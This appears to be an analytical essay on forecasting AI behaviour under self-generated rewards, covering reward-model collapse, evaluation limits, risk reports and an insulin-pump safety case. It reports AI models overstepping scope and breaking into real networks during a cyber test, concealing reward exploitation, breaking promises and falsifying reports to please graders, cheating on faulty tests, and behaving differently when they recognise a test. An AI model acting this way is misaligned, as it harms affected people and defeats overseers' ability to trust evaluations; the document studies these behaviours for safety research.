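For a language model, nobody knows how often each prompt will occur, so a search usually finds examples of a behaviour rather than its rate. In one recent case, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

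With 43 runs, the true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 36 per cent. The results are strong evidence that the model can behave this way, but they show little about how often it would do so in ordinary work with the safeguards on.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the searchers' skill and tools. Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as exploiting flaws in the reward models used for training while concealing that it did so. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, the only one without access to the model's weights and training data, did not. Sheshadri and colleagues have since released a similar model so that others can compare search methods.

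### From common failures to rare ones

A statistical method used to study floods and other extremes can estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. Erik Jones and colleagues applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they estimated the probability of an unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a particular piece of text, this probability can be calculated from the model's word probabilities, even when it is far too small to observe by sampling.

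Let $p_n$ be the highest such probability among $n$ prompts. The method relies on $-\log(-\log p_n)$ rising roughly linearly with $\log n$. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives a chance of about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues could predict the appearance of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

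This method is probably the most promising way round the rule of three, because it uses near misses instead of counting only failures. But like the trait forecasts described earlier, it requires someone to name the behaviour in advance. The test prompts must also come from the same source as the real ones, and the model must stay frozen. Training on self-generated signals might push a policy's probabilities towards 0 or 1, which would leave fewer near misses to extrapolate from.

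### The same behaviour for different reasons

A test can't distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, unless the grader rewards something the developers don't want or the second model predicts that it will.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the experiment on OpenAI's o3 mentioned earlier, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by changing what models believed. Outside graders supplied the original rewards. The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic news articles, memos and textbook passages. In one set, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while another party, such as users, prefers ordinary loops. A second set reverses the preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks, and measured the difference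 in their code.

The researchers put the claims into training because a model may treat claims in a prompt as false or as signs of a test. They gave two parties conflicting preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured the compact style, inferred that the leaders must support the law, and changed its code to match.

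For a test of honesty, the documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its work. About 300 replies per condition gave these rates of promise-breaking:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
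|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A developer who tested the late version only when it believed honesty earned reward would have seen it keep 91 per cent of its promises. The 87 per cent figure was close to the rate before this extra training, so the model may already have been acting as if finishing the task was what counted. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small difference for the early version and a large one for the late version.

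On coding style, the group compared four versions of the model, from early to late in the training run, across 14 sets of tasks. The tendency to side with the grader rose on average, while the way the versions resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and leaders, changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The method worked reasonably well on models with known loyalties. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or the leaders, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets.

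All four versions came from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues trained only one copy for each combination of beliefs, so their error bars cover chance differences between replies but not the differences between repeated training runs, which can be large.

In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 for a course project and failed, and published the code, the documents and every output. The project trained small add-on modules, called adapters, instead of all the weights. Using adapters is unlikely to explain the failure on its own, because Højmark and colleagues used them on another open model, gpt-oss-120b, and found a clear preference for the grader. Together the two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always.

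Neither study isolates the effect of self-generated rewards. The nearest case is Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2, which was trained partly on its own verdicts. On a test of list-building style, Kimi K2.5 favoured the grader by 2 percentage points, and by 15 after other researchers had trained it to exploit its rewards. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 33 and 86. One question of style is too little evidence to show that self-judging protects against reward-seeking.

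### Recognising a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently because of it. Newer models mention the possibility more often than older ones, and they tend to act more safely when they do, so their scores can overstate how safely they act in real use. If a model recognises a fraction $r$ of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, a clean record supports a failure rate below

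$$\frac{3}{(1-r)\,n}$$

With $r=0.9$ the developer needs ten times as many tests, and with $r=1$ no number is enough. Reading the model's reasoning gives only a rough idea of $r$, because a model can take account of a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite a result in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of such awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model had mentioned grading.

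Tests for reward-seeking have the same weakness. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models described the statement as a trap and followed the users' or developers' preference instead. One reasoned that it should follow users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward even though its choice suggested it wasn't.

When models can recognise a test, it can also be hard to tell whether they have really improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests of the British incident. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of the test.

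It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a simulation. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. By Anthropic's account, the models discounted evidence that the environment was real. A model that acts recklessly when it believes it is in a simulation may seem harmless until it turns out to be connected to someone's real network.

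### Problems that take time to appear

The rule of three treats 10,000 one-hour sessions and a single session of 10,000 hours as equal evidence. That is reasonable only if the risk of failure stays constant throughout a session. An agent that works for weeks accumulates notes, half-finished plans and mistakes, which may cause it to fail. If trouble starts only after 100 hours, one-hour sessions will never reveal it, however many the developer runs. Fifty sessions of 200 hours would take the same total time and could reveal it, but if all 50 went well, the developer could conclude only that fewer than about 6 per cent of such sessions fail.

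A system that keeps training on its own signals can change even more. Shafayat and colleagues' model was close to its best at 500 steps, but by 1,200 it answered "1" to every question. Even thorough testing at step 500 would not have revealed that this would happen. To detect such a failure before deployment, testers would have to continue training for at least as long as the system will learn in use, on material similar to what it will encounter there, and repeat the process with several random seeds.

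### METR's verdict on a low-risk claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed arguments from tests and monitoring that a developer's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have covert abilities strong enough to evade the company's checks. If that is right, the absence of evidence for serious misalignment is evidence that there is none. The report's listed limitations include that models may have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that they may change suddenly as they grow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

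METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had reviewed two earlier assessments of this kind and agreed with their conclusions. In October 2025, however, it warned that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not make obvious. In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said that its confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a serious incident. This is the same kind of evidence as a failure-free test provides, but it was gathered after release.

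Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was again that Anthropic's conclusion was right, this time mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher.

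Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, because of examples missing from the public version.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She also argues that good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the models to do well on those tests. If a system is rated low-risk mainly because its capabilities are limited, that rating will become harder to defend as models improve, even if they keep passing every test.

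## Which changes to the training make the end state easier to predict?

Testing can only examine the policy that a training run produced, but developers can also change the run so that bad end states become impossible or take longer to reach. Under majority vote, one bad end state is a policy that gives every question the same answer and earns full reward for it. A few remedies remove that reward, but most leave it in place and make training less likely to produce such a policy.

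### Stopping before the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, without changing the feedback loop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their true answers to choose when to stop majority-vote training. Accuracy on other sets of competition problems peaked at nearly the same time as on the held-out problems, so the model was close to its best on those sets too when training stopped.

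This gives a forecaster a minimum for the chosen version's accuracy. The developer can choose the untrained model, so apart from measurement error, the chosen version can't do worse than the untrained one on the problems set aside. With 170 problems, one attempt at each and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 4 points, which is small enough to reveal a collapse but too large to reveal a slight decline. The developer has to pay for the answers and also gives up later progress, since this run's accuracy peaked well below the level that training with an answer key eventually reached.

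Early gains are poor evidence of what would happen without stopping. Lu and colleagues construct an example in which a reply can open in three ways, A, B or C, and only B leads to a correct answer. The model is surer how to continue after B than after A, and surest after C. Training on self-certainty then makes the probabilities of A, B and C proportional to

$$0.80,\qquad 0.19\,e^{\theta},\qquad 0.01\,e^{2\theta}$$

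where $\theta$ starts at zero and grows throughout training. The probability of a correct answer rises from 19 per cent to about 52 per cent at $\theta = 2.2$, falls to 11 per cent at $\theta = 5$ and then approaches zero. Self-certainty keeps rising during the decline. Training ends on C, which had a starting probability of only 1 per cent, so a few samples from the untrained model might not have included it at all.

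The problems set aside must also resemble the ones that matter. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested versions of Qwen3-4B-Base from before and after its collapse in training on mathematics:

| Test | Majority vote, before | Majority vote, after | Self-certainty, before | Self-certainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.4% | 2.8% | 68.4% | 2.8% |
| CRUX (understanding code) | 53.0% | 52.8% | 50.1% | 8.1% |
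| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 51.1% | 50.2% | 48.8% | 29.7% |

A developer who watched only the coding test would have missed the majority-vote collapse. Only the mathematics tests take the final answer from a box, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to put a wrong answer there while its reasoning stayed largely intact.

### Fewer questions, or easier ones

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on random subsets of DAPO, with sizes from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, for a total of 19,200 problems counting repeats. The model therefore saw each problem 600 times when trained on the smallest subset, but only about once when trained on the largest.

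The models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, while those trained on 512 or more did. The result was the same across three random seeds at each of the three smallest sizes. However, the six runs on 32 or 128 problems are too few to rule out a true collapse rate of up to 39 per cent.

He and colleagues think that a model trained on few problems can earn the reward by memorising an answer to each, which needs only local changes to its behaviour. With many problems, they think changing the whole policy becomes easier. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

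This evidence is fairly weak. The divergence was measured on the training problems, so it doesn't show how much the model had changed elsewhere. A low divergence could also be a side effect of agreement, because with 32 problems the rollouts soon become unanimous and GRPO then stops updating the model. And if keeping the divergence small were protective, a KL penalty should have helped more than it did, though the penalty tested was weak.

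The limit of a few hundred problems doesn't always apply either. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and saw no collapse in three passes. Selecting problems by how often the untrained model was right and by how large its majority was both worked, and the second method needs no answer key. Accuracy on other tests was close to that from training with an answer key on all of DAPO. Easy problems probably help because their most common answers start with large leads, which makes the model less likely to end up giving the same answer to every question. However, the model never trains on the hard problems, where it has the most room to improve.

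The oddest result is that a model trained by He and colleagues became more accurate on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two competitions outside the training data, even though they chose its 32 training problems because its most common answer to each was wrong. They sampled 64 answers to each candidate problem and kept the problems where a wrong answer had more than 40 per cent of the votes. Early in training, at most one or two votes per step were for the correct answer, and after 100 steps none were.

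He and colleagues take this as further evidence that small sets cause only local changes. That would explain why the damage didn't spread, but not why the model improved. It may have improved because the winning rollouts shared good habits, such as finishing within the length limit and putting the answer in the right place, as well as a wrong answer. *No Free Lunch* found that formatting accounted for much of the early gain in similar training. A control run with random rewards would help to test this explanation. The accuracy of the labels was a poor guide to performance on other questions. The outcome on the 32 training problems was easy to predict, since the model became nearly certain of its wrong answers.

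Limiting the data suits a developer with a fixed batch of questions. A system that learns from its users would exceed 128 questions very quickly. The developer could reset it to its original weights before each batch, as in most of Roe and colleagues' experiments, but it would lose what it learned from the previous batch.

### Taking the labels from somewhere else

Majority-vote training is unstable partly because the policy that learns from the labels also produces them. Shafayat and colleagues instead had the untrained model vote once on every problem and stored the winning answers as labels. A policy that always answers 0 then earns a reward only on questions whose stored label is 0, so this change removes the bad end state. Training stayed stable and performed about as well as ordinary majority voting.

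Stored labels are attractive for forecasting because a developer can check a sample of them before training and knows they won't change. They don't fully protect against failure. Accuracy fell to zero in the earlier experiment with fixed rewards, although the rollouts were fixed there too. The main drawback is that wrong labels stay wrong. When Zhang and colleagues took labels from a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, only about 25 per cent were right, and that share did not improve.

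Their main method lets the copy learn slowly. At each step, a "teacher" moves a small part of the way towards the learner:

$$w_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\alpha\,w_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{learner}}$$

Here $w$ stands for each model's weights, and $\alpha$ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during the run. The teacher answers each question eight times, and its most common answer becomes the label for the learner. The share of correct labels rose steadily, while under ordinary majority voting it fell almost to zero. Training was stable with every model and dataset tested.

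Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.0 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when trained with the slow teacher, 88.4 with a frozen teacher and 87.2 with true answers. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, the slow teacher did worse than true answers, with 16.4 per cent against 24.6.

A slow teacher delays the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. If the learner develops a lasting error, the teacher will eventually reproduce it. After 320 steps on this schedule, about a fifth of the teacher's weights still come from the untrained model, so the teacher hasn't fully caught up with the learner. The longest runs processed about 42,000 problems, whereas He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run processed about 64,000 before it collapsed. In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, ordinary majority voting collapsed within the same number of steps, so the slow teacher clearly helped, but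 it may only have postponed the collapse. It also requires twice as many rollouts per question.

The other version of Co-rewarding uses two wordings of each question. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites the question with a new setting and the same answer. The majority answer to each version then serves as the label for the other. This reduces errors that depend on a particular phrasing, but it still rewards a constant answer, since a policy that always outputs 0 will do so for both versions.

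The rewording method stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the rewritten questions differed more from the originals in MATH than in DAPO. A language model's ratings support this slightly, since they showed that rewriting raised sentence complexity by 9 per cent for MATH and 4 per cent for DAPO. However, DAPO is also harder, and harder problems sped up collapse in other experiments, so the wording may have had little effect. The method also needs a capable outside model to do the rewriting. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced usable rewrites for only 27 per cent of the MATH questions.

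### Rewarding confidence selectively

Confidence rewards give no label to store or borrow, so Lu and colleagues changed how a response earns the reward. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback, works as follows:

1. Sort the words of each response from most to least certain, and average the certainty in ten windows of 100 words spread across this ranking.
2. Count one response as beating another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows.
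3. Give a reward of 1 to any response that beats at least three-quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
4. Skip responses that are too short, and skip the question if all its responses earn the same reward.

With eight responses, a winner has to beat six of the other seven, and at most two can do so. A model can raise its ordinary self-certainty just by becoming surer of words that were never in doubt, but that wins only a few windows here. Training also pauses on a question when no response clearly beats the rest.

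Between the middle and the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on training problems fell from 69 to 25 per cent with ordinary self-certainty, and from 75 to 71 per cent with the selective method. Lu and colleagues also tried simpler changes. When they gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average certainty, accuracy peaked at 76 per cent and ended at 6 per cent. When they discarded 40 per cent of responses at random, it ended at 15 per cent. So neither a yes-or-no reward nor fewer updates alone explains the selective method's benefit.

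The responses the method kept were only about 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the full set, so it is a weak detector of right answers. Its reward still measures relative confidence, and a model could become confidently wrong in all ten windows. The tests covered models of up to 3 billion parameters and at most 115 steps, and the skipping rule excludes tasks with short answers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of stability. The method is a promising way to slow the decline, but there is too little evidence to predict where a longer run would end.

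### Letting a program decide

Developers can break the loop by letting only something other than the model judge its answers. The experiment that He et al. offer as an example, which uses arithmetic puzzles called Countdown, doesn't quite do this. In a puzzle with the numbers 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 126, one solution is (25 − 4) × 6.

Their paper is unclear about what set the reward. One sentence mentions a scoring program "for reward score computation", which suggests that the program set the reward in every run. Other details make that very unlikely. The paper calls the model's own verdict the "proxy reward used during training", and whether the base model learned at all depended on the wording of the prompt that asked for the verdict. The strongest evidence is that the reward's accuracy dipped near step 200 before recovering. A reward set by the program would have matched the program's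 verdict throughout.

Most likely, the model judged whether each of its expressions was valid and reached the target, and this judgement drove the updates. The program set the reward only in a comparison run with true rewards. Otherwise, it measured how accurate the model's judgements were. During the dip, the model received rewards for expressions like 25 × 6 − 4, which is 146, by judging them correct.

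The Countdown result is therefore evidence that self-judging can recover from a temporary setback when checking takes only a short calculation, but not evidence about external checks. A few lines of code could do the same check without mistakes, so a developer who wanted a predictable result would have no reason to have the model do it.

A better example is Absolute Zero, in which the model sets its own tasks and an interpreter runs the code. Suppose the model writes a program that removes duplicates from a list, then has to predict its output for a particular list. Running the program gives the correct output, even if the model is confident in a different one. Zhang and colleagues list Absolute Zero among methods that use a language model as the judge, but He and colleagues and Shafayat and colleagues describe its reward as based on execution.

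Checking answers with an interpreter prevents the decline in label accuracy seen in R-Zero. The model still chooses its own tasks, though, and an interpreter can't establish whether a task is worth learning. Yang and colleagues note that self-generated tasks help only if they remain varied, solvable and relevant. A forecaster can rule out a policy that earns full reward for wrong outputs, but still has to guess which tasks the model will practise on.

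### What an external check leaves open

The case that He and colleagues make for external checks is convincing for correctness on tasks that a program can fully check. With these checks, giving the same answer to every question no longer earns the most reward, and wrong answers earn none, however common they become.

A check that stays equally reliable as the model improves can still have gaps, and a more capable policy may find gaps that a weaker one never reached. He and colleagues describe a method that trains models to find integrals and checks the results numerically at sampled points. If such a check only compared the areas under a curve between $x = 0$, 1 and 2, a model could add $x(x-1)(x-2)$ to the correct integral and still pass, because the extra term is zero at all three points. Choosing new points each time would close this gap.

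Proof checkers have a different weakness. They confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people or models still have to write the statement. If the statement assumes that a tank's pressure is both above and below 5 bar, the checker will accept a proof that the tank's valve is always safe, since anything follows from a contradiction. Tests for computer programs are usually much less thorough than proofs. Jose and Stastny's models learned to cheat from faulty tests, which were also external checks.

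Even a perfectly accurate reward makes only the behaviour it measures easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH with the true answers as the reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 39 to 47 per cent, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 57 to 48. Majority-vote training caused almost the same fall, so using an external reward made little difference to instruction-following. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on the true answers raised its instruction-following score slightly, from 51 to 53.

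Someone who knew that the reward was correct could have predicted that both models would improve at mathematics, but predicting how their instruction-following would change would have required measuring each model separately. Motives also need separate measurement, since the versions of o3 that increasingly sided with their grader had learned from outside graders. A developer who switches the source of reward from majority votes to executed code can therefore rule out one kind of collapse, but still needs to forecast and test every other trait that matters.

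## What follows for safety-critical uses?

A use is safety-critical if a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. The maker of a system for such a use usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a system trained on signals it generates itself, success depends largely on whether the system stops learning before release and what other safeguards protect people from its mistakes.

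### An insulin pump that learns from its own confidence

An insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes could use a neural network, the controller, to choose each dose based on glucose readings from a sensor. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death within hours, and too little for a day or so can also be fatal.

A manufacturer might want an insulin pump to adapt to each patient. It could use later glucose readings as an external signal, but insulin takes hours to act, and meals and exercise make its effect harder to measure. The manufacturer might therefore choose a quicker signal and reward each dose by the logarithm of the probability that the controller assigned to it.

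Suppose a patient needs 4 units before breakfast. At first, the controller chooses 4 units with probability 0.40, 6 units with probability 0.45 and 2 units with probability 0.15. With exact updates, training on this reward converges to whichever option was most likely at the start, so the pump would eventually give 6 units every morning. In a real network, sampling noise and shared weights could lead to a different dose.

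### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning. "The pump is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so the manufacturer splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one:

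| Claim about the pump | Evidence at approval | If the controller keeps learning from its confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely chooses a dangerous dose | Trials of the approved version | Fails, because the trials describe an earlier policy |
| Low confidence warns of a doubtful dose | In trials, confident doses were safer | Fails, because training raises confidence in wrong doses too |
| The manufacturer knows how it is likely to fail | Analysis of errors in trials | Fails, because learning can produce new errors |
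| It never delivers more than 10 units in an hour | A limit in separate, fixed code | Still holds |

A reliable forecast would support the claims that otherwise fail. If the manufacturer could show that learning leads only to safe policies, it would matter much less which policy a given pump had reached.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask authors to record "defeaters", reasons a claim might not hold. Some are evidence that the claim is false, such as a simulated patient who receives an overdose after the pump has learned for a month. Others only weaken the support for it, such as the fact that every trial lasted a week. The long training runs described earlier, in which accuracy rose and then collapsed, are a defeater of the second kind. The manufacturer could fairly reply that those runs involved language models solving mathematics problems, but this doesn't provide evidence that the pump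 will stay safe.

One template for systems that change over time includes the claim that the agreed changes are adequate. If a controller learns in use, the manufacturer and the regulator can agree only on the procedure that produces the changes, not on each change. They therefore need a forecast of the controller's final behaviour.

### Freezing the controller

The simplest option is to finish training before release, freeze the controller and test it. The manufacturer then has to show that every device runs the tested version, that the trials resemble real use, and that the failure rate is low enough given the harm a failure could do. Failures too rare to appear in the trials remain unknown.

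Any change to the weights requires new evidence, and so do some changes outside the controller, such as a new glucose sensor or a decision to prescribe the pump to children when the trials included only adults. Zhao and colleagues analyse a move to a new environment the same way as a software update, because either can change the failure rate.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that a frozen medical AI model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. Regulators may not notice the decline. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after release, the US database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline because it is not a reportable event.

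Freezing is nevertheless the normal practice. More than 1,500 medical devices based on machine learning had US authorisation by June 2026, and *AEGIS* says that such devices are generally locked once authorised. China's regulator goes further by not allowing medical devices to learn in use and by requiring the same input to always produce the same result, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

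Manufacturers in China can retrain a device on new data between releases, and they normally need a new submission only if its performance changes by a statistically significant amount. This rule can miss real changes when the tests are small. If a manufacturer tests each version on a different set of 200 cases and true accuracy falls from 90 to 85 per cent, the difference will fail to reach significance about two times in three.

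### Updates within limits approved in advance

A regulator can also approve a set of changes before anyone makes them. In the United States, a manufacturer can seek this approval through a predetermined change control plan, for which Congress created a legal basis in December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration explained in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) that a plan should describe the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. An update that follows an authorised plan does not need a new submission.

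The guidance covers "continuous learning", in which software installs its own updates, and suggests that manufacturers define guardrails for it. It has no separate conditions for self-generated rewards. However, several of its recommendations would make the pump's learning difficult to approve:

- Planned changes should be specific and testable. "Learn from confidence" names a method without saying what it will produce, so the manufacturer would have to commit to something like a range of doses and a minimum accuracy.
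- The correct answers used in testing should come from the best available way of establishing the truth. The controller's own confidence would hardly qualify.
- If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the update should not go ahead.
- Tests should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version.

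The comparison with the original matters because small changes accumulate. Suppose the plan let each weekly update raise a dose by up to 10 per cent. Ten such updates could raise the dose to $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times the approved one without any of them breaking the limit.

For bounded updates, the manufacturer must show either that every policy within the limits is safe or that the test applied to each update is good enough to catch unsafe ones. If safety depends on the tests, somebody must gather evidence at every update. That is feasible for one new version a year but much harder for a pump that adapts to its owner. If 10,000 pumps each update weekly, they produce 520,000 versions a year. If 1 per cent of those are unsafe and the test catches 95 per cent of the unsafe ones, about 260 unsafe versions would still reach patients each year.

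Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows the method working in an easier case. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the software's developers retrained it under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on a locked test set. The developers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. They didn't need to forecast how training would end, because they could reject a bad version before anyone used it.

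Only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised in the United States from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The FDA is still expanding this option, and in June 2026 it created a class II category, below its strictest class, for certain imaging software with such a plan (FDA, 2026). But according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorised plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

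### Learning behind a simpler controller

A manufacturer that wants the pump to keep learning between tests could add a simpler controller as a backup. A monitor would check every dose the network chooses. If a dose could be dangerous, the backup would take over, running a fixed program small enough for engineers to verify by conventional means.

For an overdose, the check can be a single formula. Let $G$ be the patient's glucose level, $I$ the units of insulin still active from earlier doses, and $s$ the largest fall in glucose that one unit could cause in this patient. If the patient eats nothing, a new dose of $u$ units could bring glucose down to $G-s(I+u)$. Keeping it above a safe minimum $G_{\min}$ requires

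$$u\le\frac{G-G_{\min}}{s}-I$$

If the glucose level is 190, the minimum is 70, each unit lowers glucose by at most 40, and 1 unit is still active, the limit is 2 units. The monitor would block the 6-unit dose no matter how confident the network had become.

The limit would also block the 4 units that the patient needs, because the formula ignores the breakfast the patient is about to eat. The manufacturer could raise the limit when the patient reports a meal, but then safety depends on the patient eating it. The guarantee also requires an accurate sensor and a value of $s$ that is the largest possible, even after exercise.

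An upper limit on insulin doses does not prevent underdosing. A network that collapsed into always choosing zero would pass the check, so the fallback must also step in when glucose stays high. Zhao and colleagues give bringing a vehicle to a safe stop as an example of what a simple safety system can do, but a pump is harder to protect than a car because its user can die if it stops delivering insulin.

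The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues has separate guards for the environment, the health of the system and its behaviour. In the pump, these could check that the patient belongs to a group covered by the trials, that the sensor works, and that the dose is within the limit. None of them should rely on the network's own confidence, because training has rewarded it for being confident.

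A learned monitor is a weaker substitute. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) used rewards from the simulated world to train agents to cross small grids without stepping into lava. Even after training on 1,000 grids, ordinary agents sometimes walked into lava on new ones. A second network, trained to recognise and block fatal moves, made this less common but sometimes blocked safe moves too.

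That kind of blocker helps only if the danger follows immediately. In a harder game, agents jumped and landed in lava several steps later, by which point nothing could save them. Averaging the decisions of several agents, which had helped on the grids, made little difference there. Disagreement among the agents helped predict a fall one step ahead but was less useful further ahead. Insulin dosing is closer to this game, because a dose can't be taken back and its worst effect comes hours later. The pump's monitor therefore has to calculate what a dose could do over several hours, as the formula does.

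It is tempting to conclude that the network can now learn freely. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because further learning changes the kinds of failure that the safety system has to catch. If the network makes dangerous choices of type $i$ at a rate $q_i$, and the fallback catches a fraction $c_i$ of them, the rate of harm is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-c_i)$$

Suppose the fallback catches 99.9 per cent of single large overdoses but only half of the cases in which many slightly excessive doses build up:

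| | Large overdoses chosen | Slow build-ups chosen | Failures that reach the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further learning | 1,000 per million doses | 1 per million | 1.5 per million |
| After further learning | 100 per million | 100 per million | 50.1 per million |

The pump as a whole is now 33 times as dangerous. The network makes about a fifth as many dangerous choices as before, so a developer who tracked only its error rate would report an improvement.

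The manufacturer must therefore show that the fallback is safe against anything the network might output, not just against its past mistakes. If it is, the manufacturer can update the network without new safety evidence, but needs new evidence when the fallback, the sensor or the patient group changes, or when a new kind of failure appears. How well the network treats patients within the safe limits remains unknown, so a pump could keep someone alive while controlling their diabetes badly for years.

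### Keeping self-generated learning out of the function

The manufacturer could also exclude self-generated rewards from dosing. It might train the controller on measured glucose or use a conventional formula, and limit a self-trained language model to explaining the pump's menus.

The manufacturer must then show that no self-generated training signal enters the dosing system indirectly. A supplier's model may have been trained on signals it generated itself before the manufacturer bought it, or may imitate another model that was, as in DeepSeek's use of distillation. The language model and the dosing system must also be separate in practice. If the language model suggests an extra dose and the patient takes it, the model has become part of the dosing system.

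This option removes one cause of unpredictable behaviour, but measured glucose can still be a flawed reward. For example, a controller rewarded only for low average glucose could learn to give too much insulin. Updates need the same fresh evidence as updates to any other frozen controller. This still seems the best choice for the pump, since an external signal exists and is merely slow.

### The rules in late 2026

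None of the main rules for medical devices, aircraft or cars explicitly covers self-generated rewards. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

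The provision seems meant to cover a pump that turns its own choices into rewards, but a manufacturer could argue that a reward is not an "input", or that an overconfident dose is not "biased". A controller that learned from its own confidence in the laboratory and stopped learning before it was put into use would fall outside the provision, although Article 15's general demands for accuracy and robustness would still apply. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but doesn't require them, and it sets no maximum failure rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

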